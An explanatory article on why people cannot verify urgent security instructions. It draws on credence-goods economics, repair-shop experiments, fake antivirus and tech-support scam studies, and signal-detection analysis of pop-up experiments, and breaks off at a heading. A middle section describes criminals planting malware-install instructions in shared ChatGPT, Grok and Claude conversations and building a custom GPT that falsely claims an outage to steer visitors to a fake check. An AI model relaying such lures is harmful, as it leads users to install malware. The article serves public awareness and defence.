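# How people judge urgent security instructions they cannot verify

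## What makes an urgent security instruction hard to check?

An urgent security instruction is a message that reports a threat to a computer or an account and tells the recipient to act soon. It can arrive as a pop-up, an email, a phone call, a web page or an answer from an AI assistant. Software companies send genuine ones when they repair a serious fault, and criminals send fake ones to get people to pay, install a harmful program or hand over control of a machine. Most recipients cannot examine the threat or the remedy, so they have to decide on other grounds. Computer scientists, psychologists and economists have studied parts of that decision.

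In April 2025, owners of online shops received emails about a "critical security vulnerability" in WooCommerce, a program that adds a shop to a website. According to WooCommerce's *Dev Advisory* (2025), the senders dated the discovery to around April 14, told each owner that their shop was affected and asked them to install a "security patch". Plugin Vulnerabilities' *What The Malware From Phishing Campaign Targeting WooCommerce Websites With Fake Security* (2025) reproduces a copy that arrived on May 6. In that copy, the senders dated the supposed discovery to April 28 and claimed that a scan on May 6 had confirmed the flaw on the recipient's site. The patch was malware, a program written to harm the person who runs it or to give someone else control. Suppose the email also gives the owner one hour to install the patch.

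A vulnerability is a software fault that lets an outsider do something the owner never allowed, such as logging in without a password. An exploit is a method or program for using that fault, and a patch is a software change that fixes it. Instead of a download button, some senders supply a line of text to paste into the command line, a window where typed commands run as soon as the user presses Enter. One short line can fetch a much longer program from another computer and start it, so a person who understands every word of the line may still not know what the program will do. An AI agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions, can run such commands itself, often after asking the user for permission.

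### Four claims in one message

A shop owner who follows an instruction to install a patch within the hour has accepted four claims: the threat exists, the sender is genuine, the patch removes the threat and does nothing else, and the deadline is real. Any one of these can be false even if the other three are true.

Inventing a threat takes little work. *Ongoing Fake CVE Phishing Campaign Targeting WordPress* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2023) describes emails about a fault that would supposedly let a stranger run programs on the recipient's website remotely. The senders gave the fault a fake number, CVE-2023-45124, in the style of the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The add-on they supplied as a fix installed a backdoor, a hidden way in for later use.

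People can at least look up a catalogue number, but vaguer threats are harder to refute. Herley (2016) explained why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. No observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, although a failure can show that a system is insecure. Herley concluded that no possible observation contradicts a statement of the form "if you don't do X you are not secure". The argument applies most strongly to general statements like this. A specialist can test a claim that one version of one program lets anybody log in as administrator, and repeated failure to log in that way counts against the claim.

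Criminals can imitate a trusted sender, and even a message from a genuine address can be malicious. WooCommerce warned that false emails might use a web address in which the last "c" of the company's name carried a small dot. *Counterfeit installers to system compromise* (Jomadkar, 2026), from Microsoft, describes a campaign in which criminals copied the download pages of legitimate software vendors. *Fake PharmaCare PDF sent from genuine provider accounts delivers remote-access malware* describes companies that received a link from their own benefits provider's email address, so an employee who carefully checked the address would have found it correct. The link led to a fake verification step, and Windows users who completed it installed malware that could watch their screens, use their cameras and copy their files.

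The claim about the action is true only if the remedy works and has no other effect that the owner would refuse. According to the security company Patchstack, the fake WooCommerce patch would add a backdoor and a malicious administrator account to a site. Software can also fix a real fault while introducing a new one, and an honest company can publish a patch that only partly fixes its fault. The owner sees much the same thing in all these cases, perhaps a short notice that the installation has finished.

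A deadline is a prediction about when harm will come if the recipient does nothing. It can be false even when the fault is real, for instance if no attacker has yet found a way to use it. It can also be made up. Keverenge (2026), in *PSA*, reported "Critical Update Required" pop-ups in Chrome, Brave and Opera that presented the update as necessary to keep using the browser. Users who clicked got a potentially malicious script, and the likely source was a browser extension already on their machines. A short deadline also leaves the recipient less time to check everything else, so a criminal has reason to add one to any story.

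### A repair the buyer cannot judge

Economists have studied the same difficulty in car repair and medicine. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of credence qualities, which a buyer cannot evaluate in normal use and can assess only with further, costly information. Its example was the removal of an appendix, which is the right treatment only if the organ was diseased. People can judge a shirt before they pay for it and a restaurant meal once they have eaten it, but they cannot judge the quality of a credence good, such as the appendix operation, even after receiving it.

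Much of the difficulty arises because the expert who diagnoses the problem also sells the solution, as a car mechanic does. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways an expert can exploit this: overtreatment, an expensive repair where a cheap one would do; undertreatment, a repair too small to fix the fault; and overcharging, a bill for more than the expert provided. An owner whose car runs again can see that the problem is gone, but not whether the mechanic replaced an engine that needed only an adjustment. This is why owners are traditionally advised to ask for the old part back. It shows that the mechanic changed something, and an owner who knows how to inspect the part may also learn whether the change was necessary.

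A security fix is harder to check than the repair of a car that will not start, because a vulnerability usually gives the owner no symptom to watch before or after the fix. An online shop takes orders the day before a patch and the day after, whether the threat was real or invented. A computer that runs normally after the patch therefore does not show that the patch was needed, and it hardly shows that the patch worked, since malware may also run unnoticed. There is also no replaced part to inspect. Winand Emons notes in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were sound. He adds that a toothache does not prove that the dentist left out necessary treatment, because the tooth may have been healthy at the last check-up. Similarly, a break-in a month after a patch is weak evidence against the patch, because the intruder may have used a different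 fault.

In fake antivirus sales and fraudulent support calls, the criminal both diagnoses the problem and sells the cure, as a mechanic does. Legitimate experts also abuse this position. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) summarises a Swiss experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. This is the credence goods experiment closest to a false security alarm, because there was nothing to repair. The count does not distinguish fraud from honest misjudgement, but the patient would have paid for unnecessary treatment in either case.

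### The computer-repair experiment

*Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (University of Cologne, 2016) describes how the economists Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter tested computer repair shops. They took identical computers with identical damage to 61 shops, selected at random from 251 along Austria's east–west axis. They had destroyed a memory module in each computer, which normally takes no more than half an hour to fix, and had made sure that nothing else was wrong. The fault was easy to diagnose because, as TechSpot reported, the computer displayed a start-up message that correctly pointed to the memory. Some customers said they would pay for the repair themselves and needed a receipt. The others said they needed a receipt because their insurance would cover the cost. The two groups otherwise behaved the same way.

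The shops repaired 58 of the 61 computers. They charged an average of €70.17 when the customer was paying and €128.68 when an insurer was, over 80 per cent more. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter attributed about 70 per cent of the extra cost to longer working time. Among the 27 shops that put hours on the invoice, the average was 33 minutes for customers without insurance and 61 minutes for those with it. In five of the insured cases, the shop also made repairs that the computer did not need, and those bills averaged €200.58.

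The economists could tell when a repair was useless because they had broken the computers themselves. An ordinary customer sees only one bill and nearly always gets back a working computer, so a bill for 61 minutes looks as reasonable as one for 33. The figures for hours come from fewer than half of the shops, and because every computer in the experiment was faulty, the results don't show how often repairers invent faults. They do show that the price depended on how closely the shop expected anyone to question it. When the economists surveyed 15 repair shops about the reasons, most chose the explanation that insured customers worry less about cost because a third party pays.

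### What checking costs

Checking an instruction takes time, skill and effort. A recipient who lacks the skill can ask a second expert. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020), in *On the value of second opinions*, tested whether customers gain anything by mentioning a second opinion. Their undercover customers took computers with ruined memory modules to 103 shops in four German cities. Some said only that they had bought the computer used and that it did not start. Others added a diagnosis from another shop, which was either correct (a hardware problem) or incorrect (an irreparable problem).

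Neither remark led to more successful repairs. The average price of a successful repair was about €189 with no second opinion, €212 with the correct one and €242 with the incorrect one, and only the incorrect opinion made a significant difference compared with none. Bindra and colleagues suggest that a customer who repeats a wrong diagnosis reveals his inexperience, or that shops expect a person on a second visit to accept whatever they recommend. The experiment tested announcing a second opinion, not comparing two, which may well be more useful. Equally important here, about a quarter of the shops failed to repair a fault that the researchers' technicians thought an expert should diagnose in less than ten minutes. The researchers attribute this to lack of skill, so an adviser with no wish to cheat can still be wrong.

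An instruction may be checkable in principle, but not by the person who receives it. Security companies could examine the fake WooCommerce patch and publish what it did, but the shop owner had only an hour to check the same file.

| Claim | What an expert could do | What the shop owner can probably do in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The threat exists | Look up the vulnerability and try the exploit on a copy of the site | Search for an announcement by the software company |
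| The sender is genuine | Examine the address character by character and trace the email's route | Read the address on the screen, or contact the company and hope for a quick reply |
| The action removes the threat and does nothing else | Read the program's code and run it on an isolated machine | Install it and see whether the shop still works |
| The deadline is real | Look for signs that attackers are already using the fault | Ask somebody who knows more |

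Knowing the right rule can make an urgent instruction very easy to check. Patchstack stated that WooCommerce and WordPress, the system it runs on, would never ask users to download and install a patch by hand, because they release a new version instead. An owner who knows this can delete the email in seconds without reading any code. But WooCommerce said its genuine security messages direct users to an official download page or to the public WordPress collection of add-ons, so an owner who applied Patchstack's rule strictly might throw away a real message. An owner who relied on WooCommerce's description would have to recognise the official page, which the criminals had imitated.

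### Two ways to be wrong

A recipient who cannot check an instruction has to guess, and may obey a false one or ignore a true one. Both kinds can circulate within weeks of each other. *【大きな更新が続いた週に】「今すぐ更新してください」のメール・ポップアップは開かない* (シェミハザ, 2026), a Japanese post, lists genuine updates to Chrome and Firefox on October 20, 2026, and official notices about Java and PHP over the next two days. It also cites a report by Japan's anti-phishing council that emails using supposed app updates to spread malicious apps rose sharply in September. The senders changed their wording and the brand they imitated every few days. シェミハザ found no official report of fakes that exploited the October updates. But someone who decided in September to ignore every update notice would have avoided the fakes and also missed the October fixes, unless their programs updated automatically.

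Victim counts include only people who obeyed a false instruction. Someone who installs a fake patch can report an emptied account or a ruined website to the police, but someone who deletes a genuine warning usually has nothing to report, often because no attack follows. If an attack does come weeks later, the victim may never connect it with the deleted message, and the police record the case as a break-in.

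Counting only the victims of false instructions can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 people each receive one genuine instruction and one false one, and 80 obey the genuine instruction while 20 obey the false one. After a public campaign teaches everyone to distrust such messages, 30 obey the genuine instruction and 5 obey the false one. The number of victims has fallen by three quarters, but the number who ignored a genuine instruction has risen from 20 to 70, and total errors have risen from 40 to 75. Whether this outcome is worse depends on the harm each error does, since installing one fake patch may do more damage than missing dozens of real updates. But people have only become readier to refuse (a change in response bias) and no better at telling genuine instructions from false ones (discrimination). Either change could reduce the number of victims, so that number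 alone can't show which occurred.

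## How do scams make a false threat convincing?

People who obey a false security instruction have often seen something that looked like proof. Sellers of fake antivirus software show them scan results and ask for money. Fake technicians ask for money and for access to the victim's computer, where they open alarming screens. In paste-and-run scams, criminals ask only for the few keystrokes it takes to copy and run a harmful command, sometimes on the pretext of checking that the visitor is human.

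### Fake antivirus software

Fake antivirus software is a form of scareware, meaning software or web pages that display invented threats to make people pay, install something or call a number. *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues, 2011) examines three businesses that sold it. The researchers ran suspicious programs in a test system and noticed that newly installed fake antivirus software contacted particular servers. They showed this evidence to the companies hosting the servers, which shut the servers down and gave the researchers access to their contents, including records of installations, sales, refunds and conversations with customers.

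Fake antivirus scams often began in a browser. Criminals bought advertisements, or filled web pages with popular search phrases, such as news of a celebrity's death, so that the pages ranked higher in search results. A visitor then saw a window that imitated a virus scan and listed infections. A web page can show such a window without examining any files on the visitor's computer. The program it offered to remove the infections was the fake antivirus software.

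Once installed, the program displayed repeated warnings about infections and attempted intrusions. The sellers called it a free trial that could detect threats but not remove them. Some versions also stopped the owner from opening files, websites or Task Manager, the Windows tool for closing programs, supposedly for the owner's protection. By then the program itself was making the computer misbehave.

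To remove the threats that fake antivirus software reported, the computer's owner had to buy a licence, usually for $50 to $100. The seller then sent a licence key that switched off the false alerts. Because the warnings stopped after payment, the repair seemed to have worked. A genuine patch rarely offers such clear evidence, but the sellers had created the warnings themselves and could turn them off.

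All three businesses also ran customer support, through written requests and live chat. Most customers who got in touch were upset, had realised the software was a scam and wanted to know how to remove it. Support staff typically told them how, but warned that the computer was still infected and claimed that competitors, meaning the makers of real antivirus software, were slandering the product.

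### What the fake antivirus businesses earned

Stone-Gross and colleagues called the businesses AV1, AV2 and AV3 to protect police investigations. The table shows refunds and disputed charges as percentages of sales.

| Business | Period of records | Installations | Sales | Sales per 100 installations | Revenue | Refunds | Disputed charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | About 3 months in 2010 | 8,403,008 | 189,342 | 2.25 | $11.3 million | 3.0% | 0.8% |
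| AV2 | 16 months, 2009–2010 | 6,624,508 | 137,219 | 2.07 | $5.0 million | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| AV3 | March 2008 to August 2010 | 91,305,640 | 1,969,953 | 2.16 | $116.9 million | 7.7% | 1.6% |

Two of these percentages differ from those printed in the paper. The paper reports a sales rate of 2.4 per cent for AV1, but its counts give 2.25 per cent. It reports a refund rate of 7.1 per cent for AV3, but 151,553 refunds on 1,969,953 sales is 7.7 per cent. The revenue figures for AV2 and AV3 may be too low, because they are smaller than the number of sales multiplied by the lowest listed price. AV2's cheapest licence cost $49.95, and 137,219 sales at that price would have brought in nearly $6.9 million. Discounts or incomplete records might explain the gap.

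Across the three businesses, about one installation in 46 led to a sale. This rate doesn't measure how many people believed the false scan. It includes some installations that the owners never chose, because criminals used browser faults to install the software secretly or sent it to computers they already controlled. It also leaves out everyone who saw the false scan and closed the window.

A low rate was enough to make a lot of money. AV1 took in about $1.35 for every installation and paid partners a commission to spread the software. Partners of the three businesses could earn 30 to 80 per cent of the sales they brought in, and AV1's most successful partner made more than $1.8 million in roughly two months.

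Between 0.8 and 2.2 per cent of sales ended in a chargeback, in which the card issuer reverses a payment that the buyer has reported as fraudulent. Including refunds, customers got their money back for about 4 per cent of AV1's sales, 11 per cent of AV2's and 9 per cent of AV3's. The other buyers did not necessarily stay convinced, since some may have discovered the fraud too late and others may have decided that $60 was not worth an argument.

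The criminals gave refunds because they needed to keep accepting cards. Asking for cash or a cheque would have looked suspicious, and payment processors, the companies that pass card payments on, could drop a seller with too many chargebacks. AV3's main processor froze its account for about a month in March 2009 because of its chargebacks. AV3 then gave more refunds, and its chargebacks fell.

Stone-Gross and colleagues built a simple model of this behaviour. An honest seller refunds a constant share, α, of the requests it receives. A fraudulent seller refunds the same share while its chargebacks are far below the processor's limit, but raises the share to α + β once the running total of chargebacks comes within some distance D of the limit. Its refunds should therefore rise when chargebacks do. After adjusting for recent sales, the researchers found that 100 additional chargebacks in a day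 at AV1 were associated with about 64 additional refunds, with a plausible range of 16 to 112.

The researchers could not observe how many refunds customers asked for each day, so they used sales as a substitute. Chargebacks and refunds could therefore have risen together because many customers discovered the fraud on the same day, even if the seller had no strategy. AV3's actions after its processor froze the account are perhaps clearer evidence that the refunds were deliberate.

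Searching for the product's name did not always expose the fraud either. Complaints usually took three to seven days to appear on consumer forums, and sellers could change the name, so someone who looked up the newest one might find no complaints. AV2 had server problems and kept its names for longer. It also had the highest refund and chargeback rates, which the researchers attributed to the old names.

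### Support calls

In a technical-support scam, a scammer posing as a technician claims to find a fault, usually over remote access, and charges to repair it. Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis (2016), in *Dial One for Scam*, built a program that looked for the web pages where these scams begin. In 36 weeks it found pages on 8,698 web domains, with 1,581 phone numbers. The pages carried the logos of well-known companies or imitated Windows error screens, and repeated alert boxes made them hard to leave. On 87 per cent of the pages, an alarm sounded or a computer voice described the danger. The victim then dialled the number on the screen, so the conversation began like any other call to a helpline.

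The three researchers called 60 scammers, posing as people who could use a computer but knew nothing about how it worked. They gave each scammer remote access to a virtual machine, a simulated computer running Windows 7. To make it look like somebody's own computer, they installed programs, saved pictures and documents, and browsed news and video sites with the clock set back by up to two years. They used only popular sites and programs, and were confident that the machine had no malware.

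The scammers connected to callers' computers through ordinary remote-support software, and two products were used in 81 per cent of the calls. Some makers of this software warn users not to let strangers connect. Some scammers worked these warnings into their script to reassure the caller, while others supplied older versions without them.

Then came the diagnosis. Scammers opened screens that exist on any Windows computer and explained what they supposedly meant.

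| What the scammer opened | Share of calls | What the scammer claimed | What it normally shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of Windows services, many of them stopped | 67% | Hackers had stopped them | Background programs, many of which Windows leaves off |
| Event Viewer, a log kept by Windows | 52% | The errors came from hackers | Routine errors and notices, for use in troubleshooting |
| A list of network connections | 40% | Each outside connection was an attacker | Programs exchanging data with other computers |
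| A list of files running down a command window | 40% | A virus scan was under way | The names of files on the disk |

Most of what the victim saw was therefore genuine. The services had stopped and the log did contain errors, but the victim needed the scammer to explain what that meant. These screens look much the same on a healthy computer, so they are no evidence of infection, but only someone who knows what a healthy computer looks like can tell. A victim who opened the same log on a friend's computer would probably find errors there too, but few people are likely to think of this while the scammer is talking.

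The list of files needed less explanation. While the names ran down the screen, the scammer typed or pasted a message such as "Virus detected", which appeared only after the list had finished. The victim would probably think the computer had produced this message. In half of the calls, the scammer named a specific piece of malware. Some also opened a web page about it and had the caller read aloud the description of the damage it does. The page could be accurate, but the claim that the caller's computer had this malware was false.

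Although the web pages were urgent, the scammers were patient on the phone and took an average of 17 minutes to name a price. In five transcribed calls, the scammers spoke an average of 1,367 words and the callers 530. Many scammers praised the computer's processor and memory before looking for infections, typically to suggest that such a good machine was worth repairing.

Prices ranged from $69.99 for the cheapest package to $999.99 for the most expensive, with an average of $290.90. When the researchers asked for the cheapest package, scammers typically recommended the middle one as better value. In the last ten calls, the researchers said they did not believe the diagnosis. Six scammers stayed polite and tried to prove their company was legitimate by showing its website and other pages. The other four became rude and soon ended the call, and one scammer set a password on the machine before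 disconnecting.

Looking up the phone number would have exposed only a minority of the scams. The researchers checked six complaint websites and five popular phone apps, which together had records of 27.4 per cent of the 1,581 scam numbers. Some apps identified scam numbers as belonging to legitimate repair businesses, Dell or McAfee.

Because the researchers never paid, their calls show how scammers build a diagnosis but not what they do with a victim's card or computer afterwards. The calls also don't show how many real callers pay. Miramirkhani and colleagues estimated that scammers had earned more than $9.7 million through 142 of the domains, assuming that 2 per cent of 1,688,412 visitors bought a package at about $290. They took the 2 per cent from Stone-Gross and colleagues' fake antivirus study, which counted sales per installation rather than per visitor. Many people who land on a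 scam page probably just close it, so the true total could be far lower.

### Misleading scans from established companies

Customers of a well-known shop could also get a misleading diagnosis. Staff at the office-supply chain Office Depot ran a program called PC Health Check on customers' computers and used the results to sell repairs. In March 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Office Depot would pay $25 million and its software supplier, Support.com, would pay $10 million to settle a complaint about the program.

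According to the FTC, the program began by asking four questions about whether the computer had become slow, crashed often, displayed virus warnings, or had pop-ups or similar problems. If the customer answered yes to any of them, the program reported symptoms of malware, whatever else it did during the scan. The FTC alleged that the companies took tens of millions of dollars from customers this way. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

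If the FTC was right, Office Depot's program presented customers' own complaints as a technical finding. A customer who saw "malware symptoms" on the screen learned nothing beyond what they had told staff a few minutes earlier. A slow computer is a real problem, but the cause may be its age or a nearly full disk. Checking who the warning came from would not have helped, because the customer was in a real Office Depot.

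This is the credence-good problem again. A fake technician on the phone has to persuade the caller that he works for a respectable company, but Office Depot already had its customers' trust. Customers could overpay even if its staff did not know the scan was misleading.

### What victims report losing

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 47,794 complaints about fake technical or customer support in 2025, with losses of $2.135 billion. Only investment fraud and business email compromise, in which criminals use faked or hijacked business email to redirect payments, caused larger losses. Reported losses from fake support were $924.5 million in 2023 and $1.46 billion in 2024. From 2023 to 2025, they grew by 131 per cent, while complaints grew by 27 per cent.

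The average loss per complaint to the FBI in 2025 was about $44,700, more than 150 times the average price that scammers quoted to Miramirkhani and colleagues. The two figures are not directly comparable. A person who lost $290 may not file a complaint, and a few very large losses can greatly raise the average. The FBI's category also includes criminals who pose as customer support and may not be selling a repair.

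Some criminals take much more than a repair fee. Cryptocurrency featured in 17,355 of the support complaints, and those complaints accounted for $1.23 billion, or 57 per cent of the losses. The FBI also describes criminals who pose as technicians or officials and send couriers to collect cash and precious metals from victims. It received roughly 725 complaints about gold couriers in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million.

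People aged 60 or over made about 45 per cent of the support complaints and reported 49 per cent of the losses. This does not necessarily mean that older people are easier to deceive, since scammers may contact them more often, or they may have more savings to lose or be more willing to complain.

The FBI does not list paste-and-run scams as a separate type of crime. A person who ran a harmful command might report malware, identity theft or a breach of personal data, depending on what the criminals did next. The FBI's $19.4 million total for malware is therefore a poor measure of how much these scams cost.

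### Paste-and-run scams

In the paste-and-run scam that security companies call ClickFix, criminals present a small problem, then offer a solution in a few easy steps: copy some text, open a particular window, paste the text and press Enter. The text is a command that downloads malware. Huntress, a security company that investigates break-ins, says in *ClickFix Won't Die. Neither Will Matanbuchus* that the technique was among the most common ways both ordinary criminals and government hackers got into victims' systems in 2025.

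One reason scammers persuade owners to run commands themselves is technical. Breaking into a computer without the owner's help usually requires exploiting a software fault, and security programs look for signs of this. In a paste-and-run scam, the owner starts the command, using tools that came with the computer. Microsoft (2025) notes that a campaign that relies on a person in this way could get past automated defences. It suggests that organisations block the Run dialog, a small Windows box for starting programs and commands, for employees who do not need it.

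The criminals also choose pretexts that people are used to. Many websites ask visitors to prove that they are human, for instance by ticking a box, and Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, handles much of this checking. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign called TerminalFix, in which criminals broke into real websites and laid a false Cloudflare check over the page, so that visitors saw what looked like the site's usual protection.

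In TerminalFix, the false check looked like the ones people complete every day, but it directed visitors to Windows Terminal or PowerShell, two tools for typing commands, instead of the Run dialog. Long commands are more likely to work in these tools. Visitors who followed the steps gave the criminals a lasting connection through their computer into the network around it.

A fake human check doesn't mention a threat, so it isn't strictly an urgent security instruction, but it shows that criminals can get people to run a harmful command without frightening them. People who see a virus warning at least know they are making a decision about security, whereas people who think they are proving they are human may not notice any decision, and so may have no reason to check the instruction.

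Reading the text before pressing Enter may not help either. Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) describes a campaign in which criminals encoded the command as a string of letters and numbers. A programmer could decode it, but would find only an order to fetch further instructions from elsewhere.

### Lures on genuine chatbot sites

People often decide whether to trust a page by looking at its address. Criminals exploit this by placing their instructions on the real websites of AI companies. The AI assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let users publish a conversation as a page that anyone with the link can read. A shared conversation therefore has the company's address, although a stranger may have prepared everything in it.

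Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a Mac user who searched in December 2025 for a way to clear disk space. Two conversations on the real ChatGPT and Grok sites appeared high in the results. Criminals had steered each conversation towards harmful instructions, published it and pushed the link up the search rankings. The advice looked plausible because people do clean up their disks by typing commands, but the ones in these conversations installed AMOS, a program that steals data.

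Criminals did the same with Claude in 2026, and paid for advertisements to bring in readers. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* tracks a campaign aimed at people searching Google for AI tools for programmers. In seven weeks, the criminals used 106 host names (the addresses of the computers behind their pages) in six waves. They steered more than 2,000 people towards malicious download pages, though not everyone who reached one necessarily followed the instructions. Trend Micro dates the first weekly wave to April 8 and the move to shared Claude chats to May 6.

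In some of the shared chats, criminals posed as Apple Support and gave a guide to installing Claude on a Mac. In one case Huntress investigated, a victim searched Google for Claude, clicked a sponsored result and followed one of these guides. The web address was not misspelled, and the browser gave no warning. The guide's command installed a program that copied the victim's passwords, the browser files that keep people logged in to websites, and the keys to their cloud accounts.

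Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn Claude feature hijacked by hackers to launch major malware campaign*, reports that the criminals targeted software developers. The choice makes sense because developers install many genuine tools by copying a line from a web page and running it, so the false guide asked for something they had probably done dozens of times. A rule against pasting commands would protect them, but it would get in the way of their ordinary work.

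In July 2026, criminals used another Claude feature, artifacts, which are small pages or programs that users create with Claude and can publish. They made an artifact that looked like the download page for Claude's desktop app. People who searched for the app on Bing reached the fake page on the real claude.ai site, and its download button led them to malware. Huntress connected the page to incidents at more than 29 organisations.

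Every published artifact carries the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified." People downloaded the malware even though the notice was true and visible. Huntress saw only the organisations where something went wrong, so its count does not show how many readers took the notice seriously and left. The page was gone by July 22, but the download site behind it caused further incidents through August.

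A September 2026 campaign went further by having victims exchange messages with a chatbot. In *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, Keverenge (2026) reports that researchers at Huntress found that criminals had built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with user-written instructions. They named it "Plus 5.6" to pass it off as an official model. It ran on ChatGPT's real website, and some victims reached it through a sponsored Google result for "ChatGPT".

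Whatever a visitor typed, the reply was essentially that ChatGPT was having availability problems and the visitor could use a "backup domain". The link led to a page the criminals had built with Google Sites, Google's free tool for making websites, and made to look like a Cloudflare check. There the visitor got instructions to copy a command and paste it into Windows. By then, the visitor had seen a Google result, a genuine ChatGPT page, an apology for an outage and a familiar-looking security check.

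The command downloaded an installer. Palmer (2026) explains in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* that the installer included a real, digitally signed program from Canon, the camera and printer company, and that the criminals used this program to load their own code. A digital signature shows who produced a program and whether anyone has altered it since. Canon's signature was valid, but it covered only the Canon program, not the malicious code that came with it. The criminals could then watch the screen, search files, and record through the camera and microphone.

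The size of this campaign is uncertain. Huntress investigated at least 40 incidents connected with the Google Sites page, but could trace only two to the custom GPT. The others may have started there too, or the criminals may have led people to the false check in other ways. OpenAI had removed Plus 5.6 by September 25, and two days later the researchers found another custom GPT from the same campaign.

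In most of these cases, the victim found the scam while searching for a program or for help with a problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* cites an estimate by Push Security, another security company, that people reach four out of five paste-and-run scams through search results. The company's customers may not be typical of all users, but if the estimate is even roughly right, the common advice to distrust unexpected messages does not address most of these scams.

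## How well can people tell a genuine warning from a fake one?

Unlike fraud records, experiments can show both how often people accept fake messages and how often they reject genuine ones, because the researchers know which messages are fake. In one experiment, students who had to decide quickly accepted fakes almost as often as genuine messages. People do better when they have more time or have been taught what to look for, but they still accept many fakes.

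### Fake pop-ups during a search task

NC State's *New Study Highlights Risk of Fake Popup Warnings for Internet Users* describes a 2008 experiment by David Sharek, Cameron Swofford and Michael Wogalter at North Carolina State University. Undergraduates did search tasks on a computer while warnings appeared. The genuine ones simulated warnings from Windows itself, and the fakes were browser pop-ups that looked almost the same. Techgage's *Study shows most users don't read fake Windows pop-ups* reports that 50 students took part.

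The students clicked OK on 63 per cent of the fake messages, even though the researchers had told them that some of what they saw would be false. They seldom took the safer option of closing the box. According to Konigi's *Study of User Response to Fake Dialogs*, nearly half said they only cared about getting rid of the messages, so clicking OK did not necessarily mean they believed them.

The 63 per cent figure for fake warnings does not, on its own, measure how well the students told them from genuine ones. If they also clicked OK on 63 per cent of the genuine warnings, they did not distinguish between the two at all, whereas a rate of 95 per cent would mean they distinguished fairly well. Measuring discrimination requires both percentages and a way to combine them.

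### Separating judgement from caution

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people tell genuine warnings from fake ones. Engineers had already worked on the same problem with radar, where an operator has to decide whether a faint mark on the screen is an aircraft. An operator who reports every mark never misses an aircraft but raises many false alarms.

The recipient's impressions of how genuine messages are can be pictured as points on a line, with the most convincing messages on the right. Genuine messages tend to fall further to the right than fakes, but the two groups overlap because some genuine messages are clumsy and some fakes are well made. The recipient obeys every message to the right of a cut-off. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups' averages, and response bias is the position of the cut-off. A more cautious person moves the cut-off to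 the right and so obeys fewer messages, both genuine and fake.

Let H be the share of genuine instructions that people obey and F the share of false ones. Then:

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. A d′ of 0 means that people obey genuine and false instructions equally often. With a d′ of 1 and no bias, they obey 69 per cent of the genuine ones and 31 per cent of the false ones. A negative c means that people generally lean towards obeying, and a positive c means that they lean towards refusing.

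Suppose a company's staff obey 80 per cent of genuine instructions and 60 per cent of false ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(60%) is 0.25, d′ is 0.59 and c is −0.55. After training, they obey 50 per cent of genuine instructions and 28 per cent of false ones. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(28%) is −0.58, d′ is 0.58 and c is 0.29.

The staff's clicks on fakes have fallen by more than half, but their d′ has hardly changed. Like the people in the earlier example of a public campaign, they have become more cautious but no better at telling genuine warnings from fake ones.

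Small differences in d′ mean little, because the formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, and researchers can rarely check this with a handful of messages. Applying the formulas to group averages, as below, also hides differences between individuals.

### Genuine and imitation update messages

Williams, Morgan and Joinson (2017), in *Press accept to update now*, measured how often people accepted genuine and fake security messages. They gave 87 psychology students a memory task in which a string of nine letters and numbers appeared for nine seconds and the students then had to write it down. In nine of the 36 rounds, a security message interrupted them before they could write, and they had to accept or decline it to continue.

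All nine messages were urgent, and they came in three versions. The genuine ones named a real company or program and had a correct web link and a copyright symbol. The imitations had a spelling error, a wrong link and no copyright symbol. The rest named no source. After the memory task, the students saw the same messages again with unlimited time and explained each decision.

In *Exploring Older Adult Susceptibility to Fraudulent Computer Pop-Up Interruptions*, Morgan, Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 29 people over 60. Neither team reported d′ or c, so both are calculated here from the unrounded average acceptance rates. The table compares genuine messages with imitations.

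| Group and situation | Genuine accepted | Imitations accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, during the memory task | 66% | 63% | 0.08 | −0.37 |
| Students, unlimited time | 72% | 55% | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Over-60s, during the memory task | 83% | 72% | 0.35 | −0.77 |
| Over-60s, unlimited time | 61% | 47% | 0.35 | −0.10 |

During the memory task, the students took about five and a half seconds to respond and hardly distinguished imitations from genuine messages. With unlimited time, they told them apart better, and their overall tendency to accept messages stayed about the same. Even then, they accepted more than half of the imitations.

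The older group behaved much like the staff in the invented example. With unlimited time, their acceptance of imitations fell from 72 to 47 per cent, but their acceptance of genuine messages fell by about as much, and their d′ did not change. Someone who looked only at the imitations would have wrongly concluded that more time made the group better judges.

Both groups were better at rejecting messages that named no source when they had unlimited time. Students accepted 27 per cent of these messages, down from 56 per cent during the memory task, and the older group accepted 36 per cent, down from 78 per cent. A missing sender seems easier to notice than a wrong letter in a link, but a criminal can easily add a sender's name.

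These results are rough. Each person saw only three messages of each kind, and the untimed judgements always came second, when the messages were already familiar. Asking people to explain their answers may also have made them more suspicious. The participants used university computers, where a wrong answer would have no consequences for them.

### Experts and a fake virus alert

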